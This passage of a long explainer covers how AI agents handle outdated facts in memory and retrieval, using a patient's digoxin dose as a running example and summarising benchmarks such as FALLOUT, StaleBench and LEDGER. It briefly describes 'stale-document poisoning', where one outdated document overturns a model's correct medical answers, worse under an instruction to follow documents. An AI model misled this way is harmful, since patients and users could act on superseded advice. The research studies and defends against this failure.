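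| Dating it after the current entry | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Giving it an official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Putting it before the current entry | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A newer date had by far the largest effect on the two larger models. A date only one day newer was enough, and moving it further forward made little difference. The larger models could read the dates correctly when asked, so they probably followed the newer date because they had understood it. Two Llama models, from a different developer, showed similar effects of 53 and 41 points.

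Following the newer date can be reasonable. If a note dated Tuesday gives Room A and a calendar entry dated Monday gives Room B, someone may have moved the meeting without updating the calendar, so the model needs a reason to favor the calendar. When the researchers marked the calendar entry as authoritative, reliance on a note dated one day later fell by 42 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 33 for the 8-billion one, but hardly at all for the two smaller models.

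A written instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source helped little. The instruction was ambiguous here because the newest entry was not the authoritative one. "Use the order system's dose, even if a note is newer" would be clearer for Mrs Hale's agent, though nobody in this study tested such a rule.

The prompts were fixed and included the calendar entry only as text, so the models couldn't look up the room again. An agent with access to the calendar might do better if it checked before booking. Hu and Ramachandran also ran scenarios with no current value, in which the models followed the stale note 92% to 100% of the time. The models had no other evidence in those scenarios, which makes the high rates less worrying.

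### Resolving the conflict before the model reads

Software can also remove the stale value before the model sees it. Hu and Ramachandran compared this with showing the model both values, either unmarked or each labeled with its source and time. The table gives the share of correct actions.

| Model size | Both values, unmarked | Source and time added | Stale value removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 49% | 79% | 95% |
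| 1.7 billion | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 41% | 95% | 100% |

The two larger models gained most from the added information. A false date also misled them most, so an error in that information would probably hurt them more. Removing the stale value worked for every model, but the researchers already knew which value was stale. Real software would have to identify the stale value itself, and the StaleBench results with short names show how often it could fail.

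A model can find the candidate facts, and ordinary code can then choose among them. Reddy and Challaram (2026) tested this approach in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, using numbered statements in which a higher number meant a newer version.

1. A search retrieves ten statements.
2. The model lists every statement that answers the question, with its number, but doesn't choose between them.
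3. Code selects the statement with the highest number.

Across 400 trials with GPT-4o-mini, having the model make a list and code choose from it gave 78.0% correct answers, compared with 67.2% when the model read the ten statements and answered directly. When the model chose from its own list, it still got 76.0%, so most of the gain came from making the list. This result undermines the advice in the title of the paper's first version, *Don't ask the LLM to track freshness*. The direct version also used a different prompt and more random sampling, which may account for some of the gain.

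The method showed no advantage on 45 questions about real dates in long chat histories. It got 26 right, and the direct method got 29. One of the questions asked for the previous value, which code can't give if its rule is to always take the newest.

### Tests on larger models

Larger models also have trouble with outdated evidence. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions whose answers change, such as who holds a record. With web search, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 70.1%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.3%.

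To see why the two best models failed, the researchers gave them only the pages that supported the right answer. If a model then succeeded, but failed again when the researchers restored the other pages, those pages had distracted it. Distraction was the main cause of failure, ahead of not finding the right page. The distracting pages included current pages about a slightly different question as well as outdated ones, so these scores don't measure stale facts alone.

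Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied outdated documents specifically, collecting 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly from its own knowledge. After it read one outdated document, it got 74 of those 83 wrong.

In some versions of this test, the prompt told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. In a smaller experiment, outdated documents overturned 37% of a Qwen model's correct answers without that instruction and 75% with it. Many companies give their agents similar instructions so that the agents follow internal guidance, which would make an outdated page like the one at Amazon more dangerous.

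Ahmed and colleagues also directly tested the effect of dates, using 50 changes with a known end date for the old advice. They showed each model the same old document twice, once with the question dated when the advice still applied and once with it dated later. Changing the date alone had little effect. When the text also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table.

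This is consistent with StaleBench, where the models saw two versions of a fact and could pick the later one. Here they saw only the old version, and a document's date doesn't show when its advice stopped applying. If Mrs Hale's agent retrieves only the prescription of 12 January, it can't tell from the date whether she still takes that dose in April. An entry marked "valid until 2 March" would show that the dose was no longer current.

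The closest test to her case is in *When Evidence Changes* (2026), in which a 32-billion-parameter model worked with patient records. The researchers replaced the strength of a medication and checked which value the model later listed. In a set-up that did not pass the change on to the agent's memory, the model still listed the old strength for 3 of 13, 4 of 8 and 4 of 11 patients in three groups, even though the new strength was in the prompt each time. The groups are small, and the study doesn't establish why the model listed the old strength.

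### The date on a copy

None of these studies tested copied hospital notes, but copying gives a stale value a newer date than the correct value has, and this condition did the most harm in the room-booking test.

Web pages can also have misleadingly recent dates. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added invented dates, unrelated to the content, to search results and asked seven models to rank the results by relevance. The models were all released in 2024 or earlier, and all seven moved passages with newer dates up the list.

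In that test, the larger models were generally less affected, the opposite of what Hu and Ramachandran found. The different tasks may explain this. A date is irrelevant to whether a passage explains a topic well, and a stronger model may be better at ignoring it. For a room booking or a dose, the date is a sensible clue, so a stronger model may use it more.

Many tests can't detect this weakness. Hu and colleagues examined two existing sets of questions about changing facts and found that nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct ones, so a model could score well just by choosing the newest. Their controlled test includes old claims that an unreliable source has republished under a new date. For example, a page that once correctly reported a tie between two people for the most Album of the Year awards reappears in 2026, after one of them has won again.

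Mrs Hale's agent would be more likely to choose the right dose if it saw the date of the original prescription beside the copied line. The software can show that date only if it stores it along with the date of the copy.

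## Past approvals that fail when something they rest on changes

Dates help an agent choose between two versions of a fact, but not when there is only one version and the reasons for it have changed. Suppose nobody had reduced Mrs Hale's digoxin in March. The newest order would still be for 250 micrograms, and its date would be accurate, but her cardiologist chose that dose to suit her kidney function at the time, which has since declined.

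An agent that saves the results of its own checks runs the same risk. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FALLOUT, a test of this problem, and Tether, a memory system that records what each saved result depends on.

### A revoked key two steps away

In one of FALLOUT's simulated histories, an assistant checks pieces of software and publishes those that pass. One is version 2 of grouse, a library (a package of code for use in other programs). It uses version 3 of a machine-learning model called aspen, which is digitally signed with version 4 of a key called onyx. A signing key lets users confirm who released a file. If its owners lose control of the key, they revoke it, and users should no longer trust its signatures.

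In session 1, the user pasted a list of components that gave both connections. The assistant checked all three items, all three passed, and its memory saved the results. In session 23, the user mentioned a security notice that the key onyx v4 had been revoked. The notice named only the key. In session 29, the user asked the assistant to publish grouse v2. A search of the memory returned "Library grouse v2 passed verification" and nothing about onyx, so the assistant published a library that would now have failed the check. It published two other items the same way, and ran no checks.

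Every record in the memory was true when the software saved it, and no later record contradicted the result for grouse. In the propagated conflicts that STALE tests, a model can use common knowledge, such as the fact that a broken leg stops someone cycling. But common knowledge doesn't connect grouse to onyx, and the only evidence of that connection was the list from session 1.

### The rule, worked on a chain of three

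In FALLOUT, a version passes if its own conclusion stands and every version it directly rests on (its parents) passes. In symbols:

pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ pass(u₂) ∧ …

Here v is the version, the u's are its parents, and ∧ means "and". The value of own(v) is true unless something has gone wrong with v itself, such as a revocation.

| Version | Parent | Own conclusion after the revocation | Passes before | Passes after |
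|---|---|---|---|---|
| onyx v4 | None | Fails | Yes | No |
| aspen v3 | onyx v4 | Stands | Yes | No |
| grouse v2 | aspen v3 | Stands | Yes | No |

Grouse fails because it depends on aspen, which fails because of the key, even though nobody changed grouse or found a fault in it. The rule applies to exact versions. If aspen's makers release a version 4 with a new signature, grouse v2 still fails because it depends on version 3.

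### What a model can't tell from ten records

In FALLOUT's main test, a memory search retrieved about ten records for each request. Wang and colleagues argue that if those records include nothing about the failed item, no model can determine whether a saved result still holds.

Two copies of the assistant's memory could differ only in what they hold about onyx, with the key revoked in the first and still valid in the second. A request to publish grouse brings up the same ten records from both, and none of them is about onyx. The model therefore reads the same text and makes the same decision, or has the same odds of each decision if it chooses its answers partly at random. But the library should be published only in the second case. The model can reliably get both cases right only by running the check again, which is the work that the memory was meant to save.

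The argument assumes that the memory returns records exactly as stored, that the search finds the same ten records in both cases, and that the model decides before using any tool. It therefore doesn't apply to an agent that can search its memory again. Such an agent could look up what grouse rests on, then what aspen rests on, and might find the revoked key by itself.

The argument also doesn't cover requests where the search happens to return a record about the failed item, and the agent in FALLOUT did badly on those too. Using a memory of plain facts, it often relied on an outdated pass without running a check. It published in 645 of the 657 such cases where its context held nothing about the failed item, and in 199 of the 318 where its context held something. So about three-quarters of these unsafe publications fit the argument, and in the rest the model had at least part of the evidence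 but missed it.

Giving the models more to read helped, but even when both the model that wrote the memory and the agent that used it could see the whole store, the agent published 25% of the items that had a failure upstream. The researchers ran the models with reasoning switched off, so a model that worked through the connections step by step might do better.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes a simpler case with a single link. A saved memory summarises an archived record, and a newer record later replaces the archived one. The memory still links correctly to its source, and its text is the same whether or not a replacement exists. The agent has a limited number of lookups and discovers the change only if it uses one on that memory.

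### How Tether withdraws a saved result

The assistant can see the connections between items most easily when it runs the check, because the user has often just supplied them. Tether saves the connections at that point and uses them later.

1. After session 1, a model saves the result for grouse v2 with an extra field that lists aspen v3. The result for aspen v3 lists onyx v4.
2. After session 23, the model saves the failure of onyx v4. It doesn't need to know that grouse exists.
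3. In session 29, before the agent reads anything from memory, ordinary code follows the links from grouse to aspen to onyx. It finds the failure and changes grouse's result from "passed" to "not established" in the text that the agent will read.
4. The agent no longer has a pass to rely on, so it runs the check, which fails, and it holds grouse back.

The third step works even though the agent's context contains nothing about onyx, because the code can follow links through the whole store. The step uses no model and takes about 0.07 milliseconds.

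Tether also withdraws a result if any version upstream has a newer release on record, even when the older version still passes. This rule is deliberately cautious, and it withdrew 9.6% of the results that were still good. Running the check again doesn't clear the withdrawal, because the newer release is still on record at the next request.

### Results in 60 simulated worlds

FALLOUT's main set has 60 invented worlds involving software, research data or factory parts. A language model played the user without being told what the test was for. An agent with no memory went through each history once, so every memory system later received the same conversations.

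The agent under test ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and had to decide whether to publish each of 2,903 items. Of these, 1,364 had no faults themselves but depended on something that had failed. The agent could check any item, but it was instructed to do so only when its memory didn't settle the decision.

| Memory | Published despite an upstream failure | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
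| Plain facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem, which links related notes | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Plain facts, with every result discarded after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

The plain memory used the same kind of records and the same search as Tether, so the links and the withdrawals explain nearly all of the difference between 62% and 0.3%. With the plain memory, the agent did worse the further an item was from a failure, publishing 55% of the items one step away and 71% of those three or more steps away.

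Tether needed 37% fewer checks than checking everything. The reduction came from unaffected items, which the agent checked an average of 0.15 times each, compared with nearly once for items with an upstream failure. The reduction would be smaller for a team whose components failed more often.

A-Mem and Graphiti look fairly safe mainly because the agent didn't rely on them and rechecked most items. When told to trust its memory in a harder set of 20 worlds, the agent published 37% of the items with an upstream failure using A-Mem, 26% using Graphiti and 12% using Tether. Graphiti looks for contradictions, and revoking a key doesn't contradict a library's pass.

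When the item itself had failed, Tether did slightly worse than the plain memory, publishing 2.2% of such items compared with 1.2%. Tether's 11 errors of this kind all followed notices that users had mentioned in passing while asking for something else. The model writing the memory didn't change the failed item's saved result, so the agent still read it as a pass.

The researchers also tried using the links in other ways. When they showed the agent the upstream records but left the result as "passed", it published 2.6% of items with an upstream failure. When they saved each withdrawal permanently instead of working it out for every request, the figure was 2.0%.

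#### Discarding too much

Discarding every saved result after any failure was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks, because it also threw away results that the failure couldn't affect. FALLOUT favors this crude method because its failures come late and close together. If they came every week, the agent would rarely have a saved result to reuse.

Links that are too coarse cause similar waste. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) studied coding agents that had checked a program's behaviour before someone changed the code and data it was based on. In the generated projects, the changes affected about 17 of 96 behaviours. A method that treated any change to a file as a change to everything in it flagged about 88.

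Their system instead ties each result to the exact value behind it, such as one entry in a price table. It also allows the answer "unprovable" when a value has changed but the agent can't obtain the new one. In all seven projects, the smaller of two Claude models, Haiku, judged its earlier results more accurately with these records than with ordinary notes. The larger model, Sonnet, made no mistakes with the records, but it often made none without them either.

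Mrs Hale's digoxin dose should be linked to her kidney function. A link to "blood tests" would be too broad, because every new cholesterol result would put the dose in doubt.

### When links are missing

In the main test, the user supplied the connections in the same message that asked for the check. In the set of 20 worlds, some connections came in a separate session.

| When the user gave the connection | Links that Tether saved | Published despite an upstream failure |
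|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the check | 100% | 0.6% |
| Before the check | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| After the check | 65.8% | 22.1% |

The plain memory did much worse at all three times, with rates of 57.5% to 62.5%. But Tether's rise from 0.6% to 22.1% is a serious weakness, because people seldom give all the background to a decision when they make it.

If the connection came first, the model writing the memory had to find it among the few records that a search returned for the later session. It saved all 274 links for which the search returned the right record, and none of the other 52. The limit on context caused these misses too, this time during writing. If the connection came afterwards, the model had to add it to a result it had already saved, and it often didn't. Its instructions were to update a result when a session changed that result's standing, which a new connection doesn't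 do.

One missing link is enough to hide a failure. The agent published only 1 of the 370 items whose chain of links was complete, but 40 of the 81 whose chain had a gap. Long chains are more fragile. If each link has a probability p of being missing, the probability that a chain of d links has a gap is

1 − (1 − p)ᵈ

If 10% of links are missing at random, the chance that a chain is missing at least one is 10% for a chain of one link, 19% for the two links between grouse and onyx, and 27% for three. When Wang and colleagues randomly deleted 10% of Tether's links in the main set, the agent published 10.5% of the items that had an upstream failure.

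Discarding everything doesn't rely on links, so it remained completely safe in the 20 worlds, but it required 0.85 checks per item, compared with Tether's 0.60. Wang and colleagues accept that the agent should check everything if the links are incomplete and even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

Tether also needs a capable model to write the memory. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both wrote the memory and acted as the agent, 30% of the items with an upstream failure still got through. In about half of those cases a link was missing, and in the others the model had not recorded the failure.

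A replay of 24 real security advisories for the Go programming language gave mixed results. The libraries and dependency lists were real, but the researchers invented the services built on them. When a user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, the agent using the plain memory published 62% of the affected downstream items, and the agent using Tether published none.

When the user pasted an advisory while asking for something else, the model usually failed to mark the affected versions, because the advisory gave only a range of version numbers. Tether still let nothing through downstream, but only because the store already listed a newer version of the faulty component, which triggered the cautious rule about newer releases. Without that rule, Tether would have let through 54%.

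### Graded states and other support

Tether can withdraw a pass only by marking it "not established". *PACMI* uses four states. In its example, an agent plans a hotel booking, then learns that the hotel has sold out for that date.

| State | Meaning | In the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Fit for current use | A similar memory that doesn't rest on the room being free |
| Needs verification | Rests on something that has changed | A claim based on the room being free |
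| Historical only | Kept mainly for questions about the past | A decision that used the claim |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | The memory that the room was free |

A memory's state affects how high it ranks in a search. For a question about the present, the software adds 0.12 to the score of an active memory and 0.04 to one that needs verification, but subtracts 0.10 from a historical one and 0.22 from a superseded one. For a question about the past, historical and superseded memories get the largest bonus.

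PACMI answered 297 of 300 questions about invented cases correctly, and the best rival system answered 271. The whole difference came from the 100 questions that assumed an old fact was still true. Without its separate step for checking a question's assumptions, PACMI's errors on those 100 questions rose from 3 to 50. A rival system that rewrote old memories in place got only 42% of the questions about the past right, because it had overwritten many of the answers.

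Passing changes along the links made less difference. Without this step, PACMI made 11 errors in the 300 questions instead of 3, a gap that chance alone would produce about 6% of the time. Each case had only six old memories, and the model could read five entries at once, so what it read usually included the new fact anyway. Links should help most when the relevant fact is out of view, as the failure often was in FALLOUT. The researchers also gave PACMI its links, so the test doesn't show whether it could have found them itself.

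A conclusion can also remain correct when one of the reasons for it no longer holds. Suppose Mrs Hale's digoxin dose was based on a kidney test from January, but a blood test in April showed a safe level of the drug. The dose might still be right even though the January result was out of date.

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, software designed to update conclusions when their premises fail. For each possible link between a premise and a conclusion, a model judges whether the conclusion would still hold if the premise failed and everything else stayed the same. If it would not, the link is strict. When the premise later fails, the software withdraws the conclusion only if the link is strict and nothing else supports it. If the premise merely contributed to the conclusion and no other support remains, the software marks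 the conclusion as uncertain.

The researchers wrote 50 test cases and scored each system on the consequences it missed and those it wrongly flagged. StateGraph beat their version of CUPMEM by 6.9 points on consequences one step from the change and by 26.0 points on those three or more steps away.

Yiqi Wang is the lead author of the papers on Tether, PACMI and StateGraph. Each paper introduces its own test, so the three can't be ranked by their results. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) also links facts to decisions. It treats a changed fact as a reason to review the decisions linked to it, without assuming that they are wrong. It doesn't compare its method with PACMI or StateGraph.

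### A dose set for kidneys that have since changed

A drug dose can similarly depend on a test result. The usual dose of edoxaban, a blood thinner, is 60 milligrams a day. The label recommends 30 milligrams if the patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, is between 15 and 50 millilitres a minute.

*Incidence and Predictors of Worsening Renal Function in Edoxaban-Treated Atrial Fibrillation Patients* (Gwechenberger, Barón-Esquivias et al., 2024) analysed two years of data on 9,054 European patients. Creatinine clearance fell from above 50 mL/min to 50 or below in 713 of them, 447 of whom had started on 60 mg of edoxaban.

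| What happened to the 60-milligram dose | Patients |
|---|---|
| Reduced to 30 milligrams | 31 (7%) |
| Patient withdrew from the drug | 93 (21%) |
| Drug suspended | 86 (19%) |
| No documented action | 237 (53%) |

Some of the 237 may reflect gaps in the data, and a doctor might sensibly wait for a second test before changing a dose. The study used only one kidney measurement per visit, and edoxaban's maker funded it. Even so, a reduced dose was the least common outcome.

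A new kidney result, like the notice about onyx, doesn't include the decisions that depend on it. But the connection between edoxaban and kidney function is on the drug's label, so hospital software can store it once and apply it to every patient without extracting it from each doctor's notes. Extraction was the step Tether had the most trouble with.

*A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* (Sonoda, 2025) describes one system that alerted hospital doctors when a patient's kidney function worsened within 48 hours of a prescription for any of 122 drugs. Doctors then changed or stopped the drug within a day in 52.6% of these cases, up from 35.2% before the system was introduced.

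Another system had a smaller effect. In a randomised trial, doctors who received its alerts about existing prescriptions made an appropriate change in 10.9% of cases, compared with 4% for doctors without them. For alerts given while the doctor was writing a new prescription, the figures were 55.6% and 21.5%. The two kinds of alert covered different situations, but a doctor writing a prescription is already thinking about the dose, whereas an alert about an existing one interrupts other work.

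In FALLOUT, by contrast, the agent ran nearly one check for every item with an upstream failure. One likely reason is that Tether takes away the old pass, so the agent has to check before it can publish. An old prescription, however, stays active after an alert unless the doctor changes it.

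## Storing two dates and a source with each fact

Software can replace or withdraw a saved fact only if it stores more than the statement itself. The words "digoxin 250 micrograms" don't show whose dose it is, who reported it or when it applied. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that stores such details and uses fixed rules to decide which value is current.

### Five rules for new claims

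In LEDGER, a language model reads each session and proposes claims, for example that a company's payments service runs on the database PostgreSQL 14. Ordinary code then decides what to do with each claim by filing it in a slot, which holds one property of one thing, and comparing it with the slot's current value. LEDGER stores each value with a start and end date, the kind of source, a trust level and the identifiers of every message or document that contains it.

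Users' messages, tool results and changes to code have trust level 3. Documents have level 2, and the agent's own messages have level 1.

| Rule | When it applies | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce | No current value, source at level 2 or 3 | Makes the claim current |
| Hold | No current value, source at level 1 | Keeps the claim aside until a trusted source confirms it |
| Restate | Same value as the current one | Adds the source to the existing entry |
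| Supersede | Different value, source at least as trusted | Ends the old entry and starts a new one |
| Dispute | Different value, less trusted source | Keeps the claim for audit but never shows it to the agent |

Islam and colleagues built LEDGER for coding agents, but its rules also work on a record like Mrs Hale's. Suppose her clinic's agent reads these doses.

| Date | Source and trust level | Dose | Rule | Current dose afterwards |
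|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Order system (3) | 250 | Introduce | 250 |
| 2 February | Pharmacy's computer (3) | 250 | Restate | 250 |
| 4 March | Order system (3) | 125 | Supersede | 125 |
| 9 March | Copied note (2) | 250 | Dispute | 125 |
| 20 April | Pharmacy's computer (3) | 250 | Supersede | 250 |

LEDGER handles the copied note correctly, but it then accepts the old dose from the pharmacy's computer because it trusts all tools equally, including that computer and the order system. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong tool result can override a correct value. The clinic could avoid this by naming a source of record for each fact, so that only the order system could change the ordered dose.

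The copied dose could also reach the agent through a person. If the colleague read it in the note and told the agent that Mrs Hale takes 250 micrograms, the claim would come from a user and replace the correct dose.

The five rules also provide no way to end a fact without a new value. The design assumes that the model proposes no claim when a sentence only denies something. So after "Mrs Hale no longer takes digoxin", the old dose might stay current unless the model recorded "none" as the new value. A user can ask LEDGER to forget a fact, but that also erases its history.

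### How LEDGER performed

Islam and colleagues tested LEDGER on invented conversations between users and coding agents. Facts changed over time, such as which database a service used or which engineer was on call, and documents or the agent sometimes contradicted the user. The same model, GPT-4.1 mini, answered the questions using what each memory system found.

The researchers developed LEDGER on one set of 512 questions, and ran it once on a new set of 526. The last column shows the number of questions in the first set for which the model received at least one wrong value. A value could be wrong because it was outdated, came from after the date in the question, or came from a less trusted source that contradicted the current value.

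| Memory | Correct, first set | Correct, new set | Questions with a wrong value supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEDGER | 90.9% | 88.2% | 4 |
| LEDGER, searching old conversations if it has no fact | 94.3% | 91.1% | 16 |
| Whole history | 82.1% | 83.3% | 249 |
| Search of old conversations | 74.8% | 78.5% | 195 |
| Mem0 | 66.8% | 66.2% | 107 |

Given the whole history, the model often picked the right value over the wrong ones. But when a document or the agent contradicted the user, it answered only 31 of 67 questions correctly, compared with 62 for LEDGER. Its accuracy also fell as the history grew, from 89.4% to 70.5% over 540 simulated days, while LEDGER's stayed between 85.0% and 93.3%.

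Mem0 overwrites a fact when its value changes, so it answered only 27 of 93 questions about the past, while LEDGER answered 69.

The test favors LEDGER because the same researchers wrote the conversations, the correct answers and the rules. All the contradictions came from documents and the agent, the sources LEDGER trusts less. The results therefore show that LEDGER follows its trust ranking, but they don't show that the ranking is right.

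On 210 questions from LongMemEval, an existing test of long chats, LEDGER alone got 41.0% right, compared with 74.8% when using the whole history. Many questions asked for a single detail that LEDGER had not stored as a fact. When the researchers always added passages from old conversations, LEDGER's score also reached 74.8%, using about 1% as much text as the whole history.

### What was true on Tuesday and what the agent knew

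LEDGER dates a change from the moment someone reports it. If a user says "we migrated last Tuesday", LEDGER dates the migration to the day of the message. It would start Mrs Hale's new dose on 4 March, when her doctor entered the order, instead of 3 March. The researchers' test could not expose this error, because people in it reported every change as it happened.

Other designs give each fact four dates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the store recorded it and when the store replaced that record. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) adds the IDs of the source conversations and a pointer from the new fact to the one it replaced. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), each memory has a permanent identity, and every change adds a new version without removing the old one.

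Suppose the clinic's agent has a store of this kind, connected to the order system. It saved the January dose on 15 January. The new order arrived on Wednesday 4 March, a day after the dose changed.

| Line | Dose | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 12 January | Open | 15 January | 4 March |
| B | 250 | 12 January | 3 March | 4 March | No |
| C | 125 | 3 March | Open | 4 March | No |

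Line A preserves what the store held before the late correction, and lines B and C give the corrected history. Looking up a dose requires two times, as *TOKI* (2026) sets out: the moment in the world that the question is about (tᵥ), and the moment whose state of knowledge matters (tₛ). A line answers the question if

valid from ≤ tᵥ < valid until, and recorded ≤ tₛ < replaced

On Monday 9 March, someone at the clinic might ask three questions.

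| Question | tᵥ | tₛ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is her dose now? | 9 March | 9 March | 125 (line C) |
| What was her dose last Tuesday? | 3 March | 9 March | 125 (line C) |
| What did the agent have reason to believe her dose was last Tuesday? | 3 March | 3 March | 250 (line A) |

If the agent had renewed the 250-microgram tablets that Tuesday, it would have acted on the best information in its store, and the clinic would need to fix the delay between the phone call and the order. The same renewal on 9 March would point to a fault in the agent or its search. A store that overwrote the old dose would return 125 for all three questions, so the clinic couldn't use it to tell the two cases apart. LEDGER would return 250 for both questions about Tuesday.

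The store also has to recognise that all three lines concern the same fact. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) tested this by storing the same facts with and without keys that identify what each fact is about. Without keys, 70.3% of the prompts built from the store contained an outdated value. None of the 1,200 prompts built with keys contained one, but 145 included a fact about the wrong person, always after an ambiguous question. For a patient, the key should therefore include a patient number as well as a name.

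### Where a statement came from and whether it still holds

In TRACE, Xiong and colleagues separate three things a memory might record about a statement: where it came from, what later event ended its use, and what the current task needs it for. Their example is a cancelled hotel booking. The original confirmation is still genuine, and anyone can trace it to the hotel, but it no longer guarantees a room.

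Their longer example follows an agent that plans a family trip and then leaves the job to other agents for a while. Its saved plan includes a booking at the Sunrise Hotel, a train at 9:00 and a pickup from the hotel at 8:00. The family wants a quiet hotel near the station for less than $300. While the agent is away, the Sunrise cancels the booking, another agent books the Riverside for $282, and the train moves to 9:30.

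Every item in the saved plan has a genuine source, so they would all pass a source check. But the booking has been cancelled, and the new timetable has no 9:00 departure. Nobody has cancelled the pickup, but it depends on the old hotel and train. The family's requirements still apply, although they are as old as the rest of the plan.

Replacement links are probably enough when a new statement makes clear what it replaces. TRACE had no consistent advantage over simpler systems on Memora, a test with changes of that kind. It helped much more on cases from STALE in which nobody later said the old fact was outdated, so a model had to infer it. When Xiong and colleagues removed that inference step, one Qwen model's score fell from 52.3% to 26.5%. TRACE also did worse the longer an agent had been away, dropping from 73.3% to 43.3% in a smaller set of cases.

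### What health records already offer

The FHIR standard already has fields for much of this. A Provenance entry could record that the 9 March note quotes the January note. By default, the entry links whole notes, so software would still have to find the copied line.

HL7 requires a Provenance entry to identify the record it describes and who was responsible, but it doesn't require a date. Release 4 of the standard required the date of recording, but Release 5, the current version, made it optional. The draft of Release 6 keeps it optional and adds a field for why someone made the change.

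HL7 provides the two optional dates for statements that a patient takes a drug, along with an optional link to the information behind each statement and a status for entries made in error.

There is little evidence on how often hospitals fill in these fields, but studies of related data are not encouraging. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* (Kesselmeier, Thalheim and colleagues, 2026) combined FHIR data on nearly 800,000 hospital encounters at ten German university hospitals. Staff often documented events after they happened, and the recorded times didn't always match the events, so the researchers often couldn't tell whether a patient had received a drug before or after a suspected side effect. FHIR lets hospitals state why a value is missing, but these hospitals hardly ever did.

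*Data quality and timeliness analysis for post-vaccination adverse event cases* (Deady, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) examined FHIR data on 283 suspected vaccine reactions from 11 American health organisations. Most of the fields needed for a safety report were complete, but the gaps included the dates when conditions began and when patients died. The researchers analysed 13 kinds of FHIR record, which did not include Provenance.

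An agent that reads such data may learn when someone entered a fact but not when it became true. It should then leave the valid time unknown, because using the date of entry instead would repeat LEDGER's error.

### Fields for an agent's record

To guard against the faults in Mrs Hale's case and the others, an agent's memory needs roughly these fields.

| Field | Example | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
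| Person and property | Patient number; ordered digoxin dose | Software fails to match old and new values, or uses another patient's |
| Kind of statement | Order, supply, plan or patient's report | A reader takes a plan for something that happened |
| Valid from and until | 3 March; open | Outdated fact |
| Recorded and replaced | 4 March; not replaced | A late report hides what the agent knew earlier |
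| Last checked at the source | 20 April | A reader takes silence for confirmation |
| Source and its identifier | Order system; order number | A cancellation can't find the saved copy |
| First observation | For the line of 9 March, the order of 12 January | Copied fact |
| Status, reason and replacement | Withdrawn; drug stopped; none | An old value stays active because there is no new one |
| What the value depends on | Latest kidney test | A fact outlasts the reason for it |

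The link to the first observation should survive repeated copying. If someone copied the 9 March note in May, the digoxin line should still lead back to the January order. LEDGER lacks such a link. It lists every source that contains a value but doesn't record whether one source copied another, so in Mrs Hale's case it would count the pharmacy's entry as a second source for the January dose. Within a hospital, Epic's log of copied text might help supply the links.

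Software can also change a value while moving it, for example from 0.25 mg to 250 micrograms. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* describes a system for cancer data in which each record lists every change the software made and the value before each change. Staff can then trace a conversion error to the step that caused it and restore the original value.

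The agent's model shouldn't have to fill in every field. The program that runs a tool call already has the system's name, the time and usually an order number, and can save them directly. There is little evidence on how well a full set of such fields works in practice. Wang and colleagues surveyed tracing methods and found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of provenance in an agent's work.

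### What it costs

A memory like LEDGER does most of its work when it saves information, and that work is wasted if nobody asks about it. In the LongMemEval test, saving one long history cost 4.95 cents. Each question then cost 0.21 cents, compared with 4.35 cents for giving the model the whole history. For k questions, LEDGER is cheaper if

4.95 + 0.21k < 4.35k

which is true from the second question onwards. These figures are for the version that always adds passages from old conversations.

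The staff time required may matter more in a clinic, because someone has to enter the date when the patient actually changed dose. Doctors who copy notes because they are short of time may leave the date blank or accept whatever the software suggests.

### When the model extracts the wrong fact

Fixed rules can't make up for claims that the model gets wrong or misses. LEDGER failed on 47 of the first 512 questions, and the code didn't misapply a rule in any of them. In 20 cases, the model didn't connect the question to the right slot. Another 16 questions asked about a time before the first value the model had caught. Four answers were stale because the model had missed an update that was only implied. For example, "build #812 reported by Jenkins" implied a change of testing service.

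LEDGER checks that a proposed value appears in the source text, which catches invented values. But a claim that the dose is 250 micrograms would pass even if the source said "do not give 250 micrograms", because the value appears there. The wrong claim would then have a date, a source and a trust level, which could make it look well supported.

### Dates that are too exact

A compulsory date field also encourages guesses. If Mrs Hale says she began halving her tablets "sometime in March", a model might enter 1 March, and later readers couldn't tell it was a guess.

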